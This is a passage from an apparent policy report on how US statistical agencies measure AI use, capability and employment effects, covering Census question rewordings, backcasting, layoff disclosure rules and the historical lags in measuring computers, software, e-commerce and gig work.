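### Three ways to bridge a break

Statisticians have three main tools for connecting the two sides of a break.

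In an **overlap**, the agency runs the old and new methods side by side for a time and uses the difference between their results to link the series. In a survey, it can ask every firm both questions, but one answer can influence the other. A manager who has just said no to AI in "producing goods or services" can tell that a question about "any of its business functions" is meant to be wider.

An agency can measure the effect of new wording with a **split sample**, in which a random half of the firms get the old question and the other half get the new one in the same weeks. The halves otherwise differ only by chance, so a gap between their rates of AI use that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

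BTOS would suit a split sample well, because firms answer online and about 20,000 reply in each round. If 10,000 firms answered each version and the rates were about 11 and 17 percent, one round would measure the effect of the wording to within about 0.8 percentage points, at the Bureau's usual 90 percent confidence level. Weighting would widen that range somewhat, and six rounds would narrow it to about 0.3 points. While the test ran, each version's own margin of error would be about 40 percent larger, because only half the firms would answer it.

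A **backcast** extends the new measure into earlier years, as BEA did for software. It is the only one of these tools that still works once the old question is gone, but it requires an assumption about the past. BEA, for example, assumed that in-house software had followed computer purchases in the 1960s.

A simple backcast of AI use starts in November 2025, when the new wording gave a figure of 17.3 percent. The old question had given 10 percent in September, and with eight weeks of growth it would have given about 10.7 percent in November. The figure for the new wording is 1.62 times the estimate for the old one, or 6.6 percentage points higher. The statistician can apply either the ratio or the difference to the earlier figures.

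| Date | Old question | Backcast with constant ratio | Backcast with constant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| Start of 2024 | 4.6% | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| September 2025 | 10.0% | 16.2% | 16.6% |
| November 2025 | 10.7% (projected) | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The constant ratio assumes that the number of firms using AI only outside production has always been about 0.6 times the number using it in production. The constant difference assumes that 6.6 percent of firms were already using AI only outside production in September 2023 and that this share has not changed since. AI use nearly tripled in a little over two years if the ratio is used, but rose by about two-thirds if the difference is used.

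Allen's industry figures allow a weak test. In late 2025, manufacturers had about the same rate under the old question as the whole economy had at the start of 2024. A constant ratio would put their rate under the new question at about 8 percent, and a constant difference would put it at about 11 percent. The actual rate was about 12 percent, which favors the constant difference. But manufacturers had almost two more years to bring chatbots into their offices, so the result may not hold for early 2024.

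The Bureau appears to have used none of these tools. It stopped the old question and began a new series. Its methodology document explains the rounds missed because of the shutdown and states that all survey methods remained unchanged when collection resumed on November 17. It does not mention the new AI question, which began the same day.

The Bureau has data that would support a better bridge. It asked all six panels of that year's sample the old question once between July 14 and October 5, and asked the same firms the new one between November 17 and February 8. The Bureau could count how many firms switched from no to yes. Some would have started using AI in the meantime, but if use kept growing at its earlier rate, they would account for only a percentage point or two.

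### "Super Intelligence or SI"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order exempts old rules, contracts and grants. The new term covers the same technology, because the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already defines as AI.

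Starting with the October 19 collection, the Bureau asked firms whether they had used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" in any business function. In a notice quoted by Willison, the Bureau cited the order as the reason for the change.

The examples in the question also differ from those in the wording announced in December 2025, which listed technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition. The new question lists uses, including "generative SI for marketing, product design, or coding" and "virtual SI agents for customer service".

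These two changes could push the answers in opposite directions. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. A manager who skims past the words in brackets might therefore answer no. But another manager might see a familiar use on the list and remember a tool that "machine learning" would not have brought to mind. If both happened, the rate could stay the same even though different firms were answering yes.

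The share of firms that report using AI has hardly changed so far. In the Bureau's data, which Kent Applied tabulates, it was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old name, and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two. The 0.4-point fall is within the survey's normal noise. Between late January and early February 2026, when the wording stayed the same, the rate fell by 1.4 points.

A better check uses the survey's twelve-week rotation, because the firms that first saw the new name in October had answered the AI question in the summer.

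| Two weeks ending | Reported use | Twelve weeks earlier | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 6, 2026 | 23.8% | 20.6% | +3.2 |
| September 20 | 23.8% | 21.7% | +2.1 |
| October 4 | 24.6% | 21.5% | +3.1 |
| October 18, new wording | 24.2% | 21.8% | +2.4 |
| November 1, new wording | 25.0% | 22.4% | +2.6 |

The average twelve-week increase in the share of firms answering yes was 2.5 percentage points over the last six surveys with the old name, and the same over the two surveys with the new name. If AI use kept growing at its earlier pace, the new question had almost no effect on that share, though sampling error could hide an effect of up to about a point.

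The share answering "do not know" has changed more, rising from 10 or 11 percent in late 2025 to 13.9 percent after the renaming, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Since the share answering "yes" stayed on its trend, the additional "do not know" answers probably replaced "no" answers, on balance.

The new name is an obvious possible cause of the break, but nobody has established what caused it. The new examples, or the new sample that the Bureau drew in the summer, may have contributed. So may the spread of AI features inside ordinary software, which makes the question harder to answer whatever name it uses. If the Bureau had kept the old wording for half the firms in October, it could have separated the effect of the wording from the other effects without delaying the new wording for the other half.

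### Testing a change and ordering one

The Bureau normally changes its questions slowly. The Census Project (2021) describes the process for adding a question to the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual household survey. An agency has to show that it needs the question, and OMB and the Bureau then decide whether the request has merit. Subject experts write several versions, and the Bureau tests different ways of asking.

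The business survey has lighter rules, but in its 2025 submission to OMB the Census Bureau said it would allow 30 days of public comment before any substantive revision to the survey's content. The first questionnaire with the new name came only 20 days after the order. The Bureau may have considered the change non-substantive because the term's legal meaning stayed the same. But firms respond to the wording on the form, and few will have read the statute. BLS learned how much untested wording can matter when it revised its gig work questions in 2016 without time to retest them.

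The 2025 change ended the comparable series but let the Bureau count uses of AI that it had been missing. The 2026 change risked another break without improving measurement, since the new name covers the same technology. The damage to the series looks small so far, partly because the Bureau kept the old name in brackets.

The new name also makes the American question harder to compare with others. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", according to Giella, and European statistical offices still use that term in their questions. Federal agencies use both terms. Half of the 12 projects in one Department of Energy announcement about "Super Intelligence" have "AI" in their names. If a later president withdraws the order, the Bureau will have to decide whether to change the question a third time.

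A new definition of AI could cause a larger change. According to Stanciuc, the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one for Congress and advise whether it should replace the definition in the statute. If Congress adopted the industry's definition, much of what firms now report, such as sales forecasting and customer service software, would no longer count as AI. The Bureau would then have to start another series, even if the wording of the question stayed the same.

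## Capability, use and effect: three things to measure about AI

The questions that the Census Bureau reworded in 2025 and 2026 measure firms' use of AI. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Effect is the difference AI makes to jobs, pay or output, compared with what would have happened without it.

| | Typical figure | Who produces it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of test questions answered correctly | Government institutes, academics, AI companies | One model |
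| Use | Share of firms using AI | Statistical agencies | Firms or workers |
| Effect | Share of AI-using firms that say it cut their staff | Statistical agencies, economists | Firms, occupations or the economy |

AI can be capable of a task that few firms use it for. Leading chatbots can summarize a contract or a long report, and nearly every firm has documents worth summarizing. Yet the figures in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* imply that at most about 11 percent of US firms had workers using AI to analyze documents around the end of 2025.

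AI use can also spread without changing employment. Almost all the firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI also said it had not changed their number of employees.

### What firms say about jobs

Both Census supplements asked businesses, "how did the use of Artificial Intelligence affect this business's total employment?", referring to the previous six months. Tabarrok reports their answers.

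| Effect on total employment | Dec 2023 – Feb 2024 | Nov 2025 – Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These are shares of firms that use AI, not of all firms. AI users were about 5 percent of firms in the first supplement and about a fifth in the second, so firms reporting a decrease rose from a little over 0.1 percent of all firms to about 0.4 percent. Weighting firms by employment gives nearly the same results. Information, which includes software and publishing, was the only sector where fewer than 92 percent reported no change.

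Mistaken answers can easily distort a figure as small as 2 percent, and they ruined the gig work count. If one AI-using firm in a hundred ticked "decreased" by mistake, half of the reported decreases would be false. Careless ticking would also produce roughly equal numbers of increases and decreases, which is what both supplements found. The figures are good evidence that few firms have noticed an effect, but only weak evidence of its direction.

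Firms reported more change in tasks. Ten percent of firms using AI said it performed a task that an employee used to do, while 44 percent said it supplemented or enhanced an employee's work. Among the firms that had replaced tasks, the share that had replaced a moderate or large number rose from about 15 percent to 29 percent in two years, but these firms were still only about 3 percent of all firms using AI.

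The Census researchers also found that firms that used AI in more business functions, or had spent more on adapting to it, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. After accounting for both factors, they found no significant link between workers' use of AI in their own tasks and these decreases. A firm that was already planning to shrink might also invest more in AI, so the pattern does not establish that AI caused the decreases.

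Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia similar questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Their questions covered the past three years, which gives effects more time to appear. More than 90 percent of the executives reported no impact on their firm's employment, and 89 percent reported none on sales per employee. Only 69 percent of the firms used AI, so if every reported effect came from a user, up to about 14 percent of users reported an effect on employment, compared with about 4 percent in the Census survey.

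The same executives expected much larger effects over the next three years. On average they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Executives know more about hiring plans than their staff do, but neither group has a track record yet of predicting how AI affects employment.

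### What the questions miss

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks, and it normally replaces the ten who leave each year. With AI handling some of the claims, it replaces only four. Employment falls by six, although nobody has been laid off. A manager who answers literally will tick "decreased", but one who takes the question to be about layoffs will tick "no change".

The question works even less well if the insurer's business is growing. AI might let the same 100 clerks handle 10 percent more claims, when the firm would otherwise have hired ten more people. Headcount would stay at 100, so the firm would naturally answer "no change," and its records would not show the ten hires it never made.

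The question goes only to firms that use AI, so it does not capture the effect on a translation agency that uses none but may lose its clients to chatbots. If the agency closes, it will no longer answer surveys. The question also misses the effect on a start-up that opens with five employees instead of fifteen, because the firm has no earlier headcount for comparison.

The answers also don't show how large the changes in employment were. Suppose 1,000 AI-using firms have 100 workers each. If 23 firms add one worker each, 20 cut 20 workers each, and the rest stay the same size, more firms report growth than decline, yet the group loses a net 377 jobs.

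In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed moving three AI questions from the supplement to the core of BTOS in a Federal Register notice, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). One covers the use of generative AI and another covers AI's effect on total employees. The third is new and covers AI's effect on new employees, which would help measure its effect on hiring.

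Asking about new employees prompts the manager to think about the insurer's unfilled vacancies. Putting the questions in the core would also turn two isolated readings, taken two years apart, into the start of a series. But the Bureau would still ask them only of firms that report using AI, so it would still miss the translation agency.

### Looking for people who were never hired

Economists can estimate for themselves what would have happened, instead of asking managers. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, did this with RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. Their November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, extends the 2005–19 growth path of US white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer.

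*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown attribute the gap to people "not being hired in the first place" rather than to layoffs. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would in any case have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than before, the whole gap disappears. AI is also very unlikely to have started the decline, which began in the spring of 2023. That September, only 3.7 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in producing goods or services. AI may well explain some of the later shortfall.

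A second finding in the report is more persuasive because it compares industries. In those with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average. Across the broader economy it barely changed. Interest rates could still produce that pattern if they affected software companies more than restaurants, for example. Postings are also an imprecise measure of hiring. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, cites a 2024 analysis in which 18 to 22 percent of online listings were for jobs that companies never intended to fill.

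Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes earlier work with the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the most exposed occupations should have shrunk as a share of employment. This finding conflicts less directly with the Burning Glass result than it seems to, because a shortfall of 1.5 million is about 1 percent of US employment and could easily go unnoticed in the normal movement of workers between occupations.

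Following the same people from month to month is a better way to separate hiring from firing. Since large language models arrived, Americans in the occupations that are most exposed to AI and use it most have seen their chances of finding a job fall more than others have. Their chances of losing one have changed little by comparison. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that human resources executives give a similar account, saying AI shows up more in merged roles and avoided hiring. SIEPR puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026.

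Semafor cites a Stanford analysis that found early-career jobs in fields exposed to AI had declined by 4.8 percent in a year. It also cites the card company Ramp, which found that firms using AI had increased their workforce by 10.2 percent in the two years after adoption, with even faster growth in entry-level jobs. Both could be right, because growing firms are more likely to buy new tools, and firms that use AI well may take business from firms that don't. In that case, the job losses would be at companies outside Ramp's group of adopters.

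### Making employers report AI layoffs

Layoffs are easier to count than missing hires. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a private firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that employers cited AI for 142,393 of them in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella 2026) gives these figures and reports that three states now make employers disclose AI's role in layoffs.

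AI accounted for 21 percent of the announced cuts, but announced cuts are a small part of all layoffs. BLS normally counts more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges a month, so the AI total for eleven months is under 1 percent of layoffs in that period. Employers also choose which reason to give. A company with falling sales might prefer to tell investors that it is automating, and a company that fears bad publicity might leave AI out.

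State disclosure rules apply to the notices that large employers must file before mass layoffs, under the federal WARN Act and similar state laws. According to Beech, the federal notices leave out remote workers, independent contractors and people at smaller employers, and they go to state and local governments, not to a federal agency. Layoff notices also cannot cover people who were never hired.

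A New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, would go further by making companies in the state file reports on how AI is affecting their staffing and operations. In August 2026 its supporters were urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Regular reports could cover hiring as well as layoffs, but employers would still have to judge which changes AI caused.

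Beech names two bipartisan bills in Congress that would require new federal data on AI and work, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported in July that a bipartisan pair of senators was pressing for more data. The Department of Labor has also announced plans for an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would regularly analyze adoption, displacement and wages with BLS, the Census Bureau and BEA.

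Some policies don't need a measure of what AI caused. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The trigger is a series that BLS has published for decades, and nobody has to decide whether AI was responsible. But the trigger would respond slowly to a shortage of hiring, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

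### Who tests what AI can do

Statistical agencies do not test AI models. Four other kinds of organization produce most of the evidence on capability.

Governments run some tests through specialist institutes. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, examines leading models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies often give it access to models before release. Its main purpose is national security, so it does not focus on skills such as bookkeeping, which matter more for employment.

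In 2025 the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and handling physical objects. Each scale has five levels, and the top one corresponds to the full range of human ability. Experts place AI on each scale by weighing the available test results.

Academics write most of the public benchmarks. One of the best known, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 44 percent correctly in 2020, and GPT-4 answered 86 percent in 2023. A perfect model would score somewhat below 100 percent, because the answer key is wrong for some questions.

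AI companies test their own models and publish results with each release. They have the best access and the largest testing budgets, but also an interest in looking good. They decide which tests to report, how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use.

### Do test results form a series?

The AI test results that companies publish mostly do not form a statistical series, because a series needs the same measurement at regular intervals. Companies release results when they release models, and a change in the tools around a model can raise its score even if the model has not changed.

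The larger problem is that tests become too easy as models improve. Suppose two successive models score 96 and 98 on an old test and 30 and 60 on a harder new one. The improvement looks small on the old test and large on the new one. A continuous series has to link the two tests through models tested on both, much as a price index links an old computer to its replacement. The measured size of every later change then depends on that link, as it did in Zhu's price index for AI services.

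The OECD's scales avoid this by defining the levels in terms of human ability, so experts can replace the underlying tests without changing the scale. The drawback is that ratings on a five-level scale rarely change. A model could improve enough to change how a law firm works and remain at the same level.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures their capability in human time. It records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An hour of skilled work is the same unit in 2019 and 2026, so this is the nearest thing to a proper time series. However, it covers mainly software, and it gets more expensive as models improve, because calibrating a month-long task requires someone to work on it for a month.

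One US statistical agency does face the same problem with people. The National Center for Education Statistics has tracked schoolchildren's reading since the 1970s by reusing some of its questions and keeping them secret. Questions are harder to keep secret when testing AI. A tester who sends questions to a model on a company's servers has shown them to the company, and a published question can end up in the next model's training data.

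### Linking tests to jobs

Capability figures describe models, use figures describe firms, and most effect figures describe firms or occupations. Comparing them requires a common unit, and the most promising one is the task.

O*NET, a Department of Labor database, describes the tasks and skills in more than 900 occupations, and BLS publishes how many people work in each. Suppose bookkeepers spend half their time recording transactions, 30 percent answering customers and 20 percent reconciling accounts. If a model passes realistic tests of recording and reconciling, it can do 70 percent of the work. If a survey finds that bookkeepers use AI for 15 percent of their work, the gap between capability and use is 55 percentage points. Analysts can then compare both figures with the employment and hiring of bookkeepers.

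In 2025 OpenAI built a test along these lines, GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. The test shows that the link is feasible, but OpenAI wrote it to evaluate its own products and those of its competitors, and has no obligation to repeat it.

The White House wants to track how AI affects job tasks, according to Workshift's *FOMO on Economic Mobility*, but the official task data are not ready for this. Beech reports that O*NET updates each occupation infrequently, from an average of only 71 observations, and that some of its data go back to 2006. A change in a bookkeeper's listed tasks may therefore reflect the date of the last update more than the arrival of AI. O*NET's designers did not intend it to track change over time. New occupations are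 even harder to measure, and Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* describes how official data can struggle to capture work that new technologies create.

Even good task data would not be enough to forecast employment directly from capability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI at different firms between 2010 and 2023. In its framework, demand for a worker falls as the average exposure of the worker's tasks rises, but it falls less when that exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. A worker has more room to move to other work if AI can do all of one task and none of another than if it can do half of each. The 70 percent figure for bookkeepers doesn't show how exposure is spread across their tasks.

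Researchers could link use to effect without a new survey. The Census Bureau holds both firms' answers about AI and the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics data, which come from quarterly wage records and follow workers from one employer to the next. Beech points out that nobody has joined the two. Instead of relying on a manager's guess, researchers could then compare hiring at firms that started using AI in 2024 with hiring at similar firms that did not. They could also see whether the insurer in the earlier example had stopped replacing people who left.

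The comparison would cover only the roughly one firm in ten that answers the survey, and the wage data reach researchers four to six months late. The wage data also include a worker's industry but not occupation, so researchers couldn't tell whether a drop in hiring at the insurer was among clerks or salespeople. A growing number of states are adding job titles and hours worked to their wage records, and the job titles would provide the missing information on occupation.

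## How long each series took, and why

The Census Bureau published its first two-weekly figure on firms' use of AI on October 26, 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch. BEA published its first price index for computers at least 30 years after firms began buying them. Each interval is a measurement lag, the time between a technology's arrival and the first official figure on it.

### What happens during a lag

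An agency has to notice the technology, agree on a definition, collect data and publish a result to produce a first figure. It may then need more years to reach a figure that lasts.

In BLS's work on gig jobs, the longest delay came before the work began. GAO dates several of the platform companies to 2008 or later, and BLS formed a team to write questions about eight years after that, in early 2016. The team settled the wording by July. Interviews followed ten months later, because the Census Bureau had to reprogram the questionnaire and the public had to have two chances to comment. BLS then took 16 months to process and correct the answers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Over a million Americans rely for income on gig work* (2018), the estimate came out on September 28, 2018.

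The Census Bureau published results much faster once it had its questions. It began asking retailers about online sales in October 1999 and published the result five months later. It added AI questions to its two-weekly survey in September 2023, and results followed in late October. By November, the Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) had compared industries and found that 13.8 percent of firms in the information sector used AI.

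### When the clock starts

Few technologies arrive on a single date, and the choice of date can change a lag by decades. The table gives two reasonable start dates for each case. The earlier is roughly when the technology was in commercial use. The later is when statisticians had a method, a standard, a team or an obvious reason to act.

| Case | Earlier start | Later start | First figure | Lag |
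|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer prices | 1955, mainframes already on sale | 1961, Griliches makes the case for hedonic indexes | December 1985 | 30 or 24 years |
| Software investment | 1959, first year of BEA's own estimates | 1993, international standard makes software an asset | October 1999 | 40 or 6 years |
| Online retail sales | Mid-1990s, early online shops | Early 1999, Census staff start on definitions | March 2, 2000 | About 5 years or 1 year |
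| Platform work | 2008, platform companies begin to appear | Early 2016, BLS forms a team | September 28, 2018 | About 10 or 2½ years |
| Firms' use of AI | 2016, first year in Census data on AI | November 2022, ChatGPT | October 26, 2023 | About 7 years or 11 months |

Software has the longest lag using the earlier dates, but using the later ones, its lag is only a quarter as long as the lag for computers. With either set of dates, the three figures that came from new survey questions took less time than the two that required a change to the national accounts.

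The eleven months in the AI row run from ChatGPT's release to the Census Bureau's October 2023 figure. Counting from ChatGPT understates the delay, since firms had already used machine learning for years. The count also leaves out the Bureau's earlier data on AI. Its 2018 Annual Business Survey included questions about AI, and *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) reported the results in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT.

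The early start also saved time later. A draft of the 2018 questions, *Technology Module for 2018 ABS*, defines AI as a branch of computer science and engineering "devoted to making machines intelligent". The definition names no particular technique, so it still fit when chatbots arrived. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) report in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that the Bureau linked each of its 2023 questions to the definition it had already tested for the annual survey. Even so, the most common problem in the 2023 tests was that firms found it hard to decide what qualifies as AI.

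### Why survey questions came sooner

*Government Statistics*, a paper written in 2000 by staff at the statistical agencies for a committee of outside advisers, listed five options for measuring online commerce: do nothing, do research, mark existing data for later use, add questions to an existing survey, or build a new survey. A new survey would cost the most and take the longest, and the Census Bureau had already chosen to add questions.

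A running survey already has a sample, a way of reaching firms and a publication schedule. It also tends to include new companies, because the agencies draw their samples from tax and unemployment insurance records, which pick up new businesses quickly. Online shops were therefore already in the retail totals, and the Bureau only had to ask which sales were online. Bonney and colleagues explain that the Bureau designed BTOS, which carries the AI question, so that staff could change its content fairly easily.

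A new survey question adds a statistic without changing existing ones. But when BEA starts counting software as investment, GDP changes, and BEA has to recalculate earlier years and find a price index to keep the whole series consistent.

BEA also makes most changes of definition in its comprehensive revisions. Strassner and Wasshausen list eight of these between December 1985 and July 2018, or about one every 4.7 years. A change that was ready on a random date in that period would have waited about two and a half years, on average, for the next revision. The international standard included software in 1993, but BEA's January 1996 revision did not, and the next revision came in October 1999. The revision cycle explains only a few years of the forty-year delay.

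### Weighing the causes

Disagreement over definitions is the cause of delay most easily overrated, because it rarely holds up a first figure for long. The Census Bureau spent almost six months on its definition of e-commerce, and BLS settled its wording for platform work in about the same time, although researchers had no agreed definition of gig work and still have none. Software needed no new concept, since firms used it for years, as they did machines. Definitions can still make a first figure wrong, as the gig work count showed.

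Missing data better explains the delays in the national accounts. BEA collects little data itself, and BLS had no price index for computers to give it until 1991. In-house software has no sales receipts. Yet most of the rough data that BEA used for in-house software in 1999 already existed by the late 1980s, so BEA could probably have made a similar estimate then. For the last ten years of the delay, deciding whether to publish an estimate based on weak data seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the lack of data.

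For platform work, a lack of money was probably the main cause of the delay. BLS ran its supplement in 2005 and had no funding for another until 2016, so companies such as Uber appeared in the middle of a 12-year gap between surveys. BEA likewise said in 2000 that it lacked the resources for major new work on the electronic economy, and BLS had made no budget request specifically for that work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity*, a September 2026 post from a think tank that focuses on workers' interests, argues that underinvestment in statistics over the past 15 years has weakened BLS and that the Trump administration has accelerated the cuts. However, extra money does not guarantee a figure, as BLS's later attempts to measure platform work show.

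International standards have both pushed agencies to act and slowed them down. The 1993 standard gave BEA a reason to count software, which it might otherwise have done later. But countries that wait for a standard also wait for each other, and they have until 2029 or 2030 to introduce the changes in the 2025 edition. Survey agencies have not had to wait. The Census Bureau published its first online sales figure in March 2000, a month before the OECD's members agreed to proceed with a definition of online transactions.

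### Are lags getting shorter?

In 2024 the Clarke County Tribune quoted Ron Jarmin, the Census Bureau's deputy director, as saying that "for the first time that I know of", the Bureau could measure diffusion, the spread of a technology. The record on use supports him, since no earlier technology in the table had an official figure every two weeks within a year of the event that made it famous.

The rest of the evidence that lags are shrinking is weaker, because the older cases in the table concern price and investment and the newer ones concern sales, work and use. A fairer test compares both kinds of measure for one technology. The Census Bureau published online retail sales in March 2000, and BEA published its first estimate of the digital economy's share of GDP 18 years later, in March 2018.

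The same gap is opening for AI. Four years after ChatGPT's release, no statistical agency appears to publish a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. The new line for AI in the national accounts is planned for 2029 to 2030, seven to eight years after the release. That would be much faster than the 40 years software took, but adding AI is easier because AI programs already count as software investment.

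Publishing a figure quickly also does not fully settle how widely a technology is used. In the 2024 results, about 14 percent of the firms using AI did not expect to keep using it in the near future, which suggests that some of them were only trying it out. Allen's note for the Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 5 to 40 percent in mid-2024, when the Census Bureau had already been publishing for eight months.

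The U.S. Census Bureau's first AI series lasted only about two years before the wording changed. The Bureau reports that the replacement series showed use between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026. It reworded that question in October. The definition of online retail sales has lasted for 27 years, so the Bureau took less time to reach a lasting measure of e-commerce than it has taken so far with AI.

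### What speed cost and what delay bought

Speed did the most damage in the gig work count. BLS skipped a second round of tests in 2016 because it was short of time and money, then had to correct more than 1,000 answers by hand. According to Kaplan and colleagues, BLS tested the 2026 questions with interviews and an online study from September to December 2025. Four months of similar testing in 2016 might well have exposed the problem. The corrections took only part of the 16 months between the survey interviews and publication, since BLS also had to reprogram its data checks and have new weights made.

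Measuring AI quickly led to a break in the series. In the 2023 tests most people understood the question, and only later interviews showed that some service firms thought it did not apply to them. Bonney and colleagues had warned in March 2024 that firms might leave out incidental uses of AI, or AI built into services they bought, but thought the figures were still useful because they would reflect more significant uses.

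Agencies produced the online sales series quickly with little loss of accuracy, and revisions have barely changed its first figure. Retailers could look up what they had sold online, but managers asked about AI and workers asked about platforms first had to interpret a concept. A question developed quickly is safest when respondents already have the answer in their records.

Taking longer did not reliably make a series more accurate. BEA had no price index for personal computers until 1987, and it did not correct how it weighted computer prices until 1996.

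Software took longer and needed more corrections. In 1998, just before BEA began counting it as investment, business software made up 15.1 percent of investment in equipment and software, according to the St. Louis Fed (1999), so the delay had left out a large and growing amount. BEA changed its price index for custom and in-house software in 2003. Strassner and Wasshausen write that the comprehensive revisions of 2009 and 2013 paid little attention to improving price measures for information technology. Until 2017, the index for prepackaged software covered applications but not systems software, a large part of what businesses buy.

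BEA also studied a database of more than 8,000 software projects from 2006 to 2013. In the preliminary results, prices for custom and in-house software fell by about 10 to 25 percent a year, while BEA's published index rose by about 1 percent. Even if prices fell by only 10 percent a year, real investment in this software grew about 12 percentage points a year faster than BEA reported. The results were volatile, and their wide range shows how hard these prices are to measure. More than a decade after the 1999 change, BEA was still unsure whether prices for most of the software investment it measured were rising or falling.

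BLS took more care with its second attempt to measure platform work, but the answers it collected in July 2023 still appear to be unpublished. BLS gave no publication date in its 2024 news release, and in a later post it promised them "soon".

A sound figure can be published too late to be of much use. In September 2025 the Census Bureau (2025) reported from its Annual Business Survey that technology, including AI, had done little to change how many workers businesses employed. But the survey covered 2022, and ChatGPT was released only a month before that year ended.

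## Should official monitoring of AI be faster? The argument step by step

The obvious remedy for official figures that arrive too late to be useful is for agencies to work faster. But BLS hurried its gig work questions in 2016 and collected an estimate more than three times too high, so the case for speed has to be more careful than that. It has four premises:

1. Official figures on new technologies have come late or needed repair.
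2. AI spreads and improves faster than earlier technologies did.
3. Policymakers need figures on AI sooner than the usual process supplies them.
4. Official figures offer something that private data cannot.

The conclusion is that agencies should prepare questions, definitions and access to data before they need them. This is easier to defend than demanding quicker publication, but it assumes that preparation shortens the wait for data. The best evidence that it does is the AI definition the Census Bureau tested for its 2018 survey and reused in 2023.

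### Have official figures really come late?

Some new technologies have not been hard to measure. The Census Bureau published online retail sales five months after it first asked about them and has barely revised the first figure since. Histories of measurement also tend to focus on difficult cases, because there is no dispute to write about when a technology fits the existing categories. For example, the Bureau did not have to redefine anything when shoppers moved to smartphones.

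The argument supports faster measurement only of prices, investment and effects. Agencies have been slow to measure these for new technologies, including AI so far, but quick to count sales and use. Extra speed would therefore do little for data on firms' use of AI, the measure that gets the most attention.

### Is AI spreading faster than computers and the internet did?

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) measures each technology's adoption from the release of its first mass-market product. On that measure, generative AI spread faster at work than the personal computer, and faster overall than either the computer or the internet. By late 2024, 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* estimates that generative AI spread at work three times as fast as personal computers, based on how long each took to reach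 about 44 percent of workers.

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the company that makes Claude, makes a similar comparison. Personal computers reached early adopters in 1981 and took another 20 years to reach most American homes. The internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two.

These comparisons involve different kinds of decisions. A household in 1981 had to buy an expensive computer, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Anthropic's report attributes some of the speed to existing digital infrastructure and ease of use, so AI spread quickly partly because computers and the internet already had. Whatever the cause, statisticians still had less time to react.

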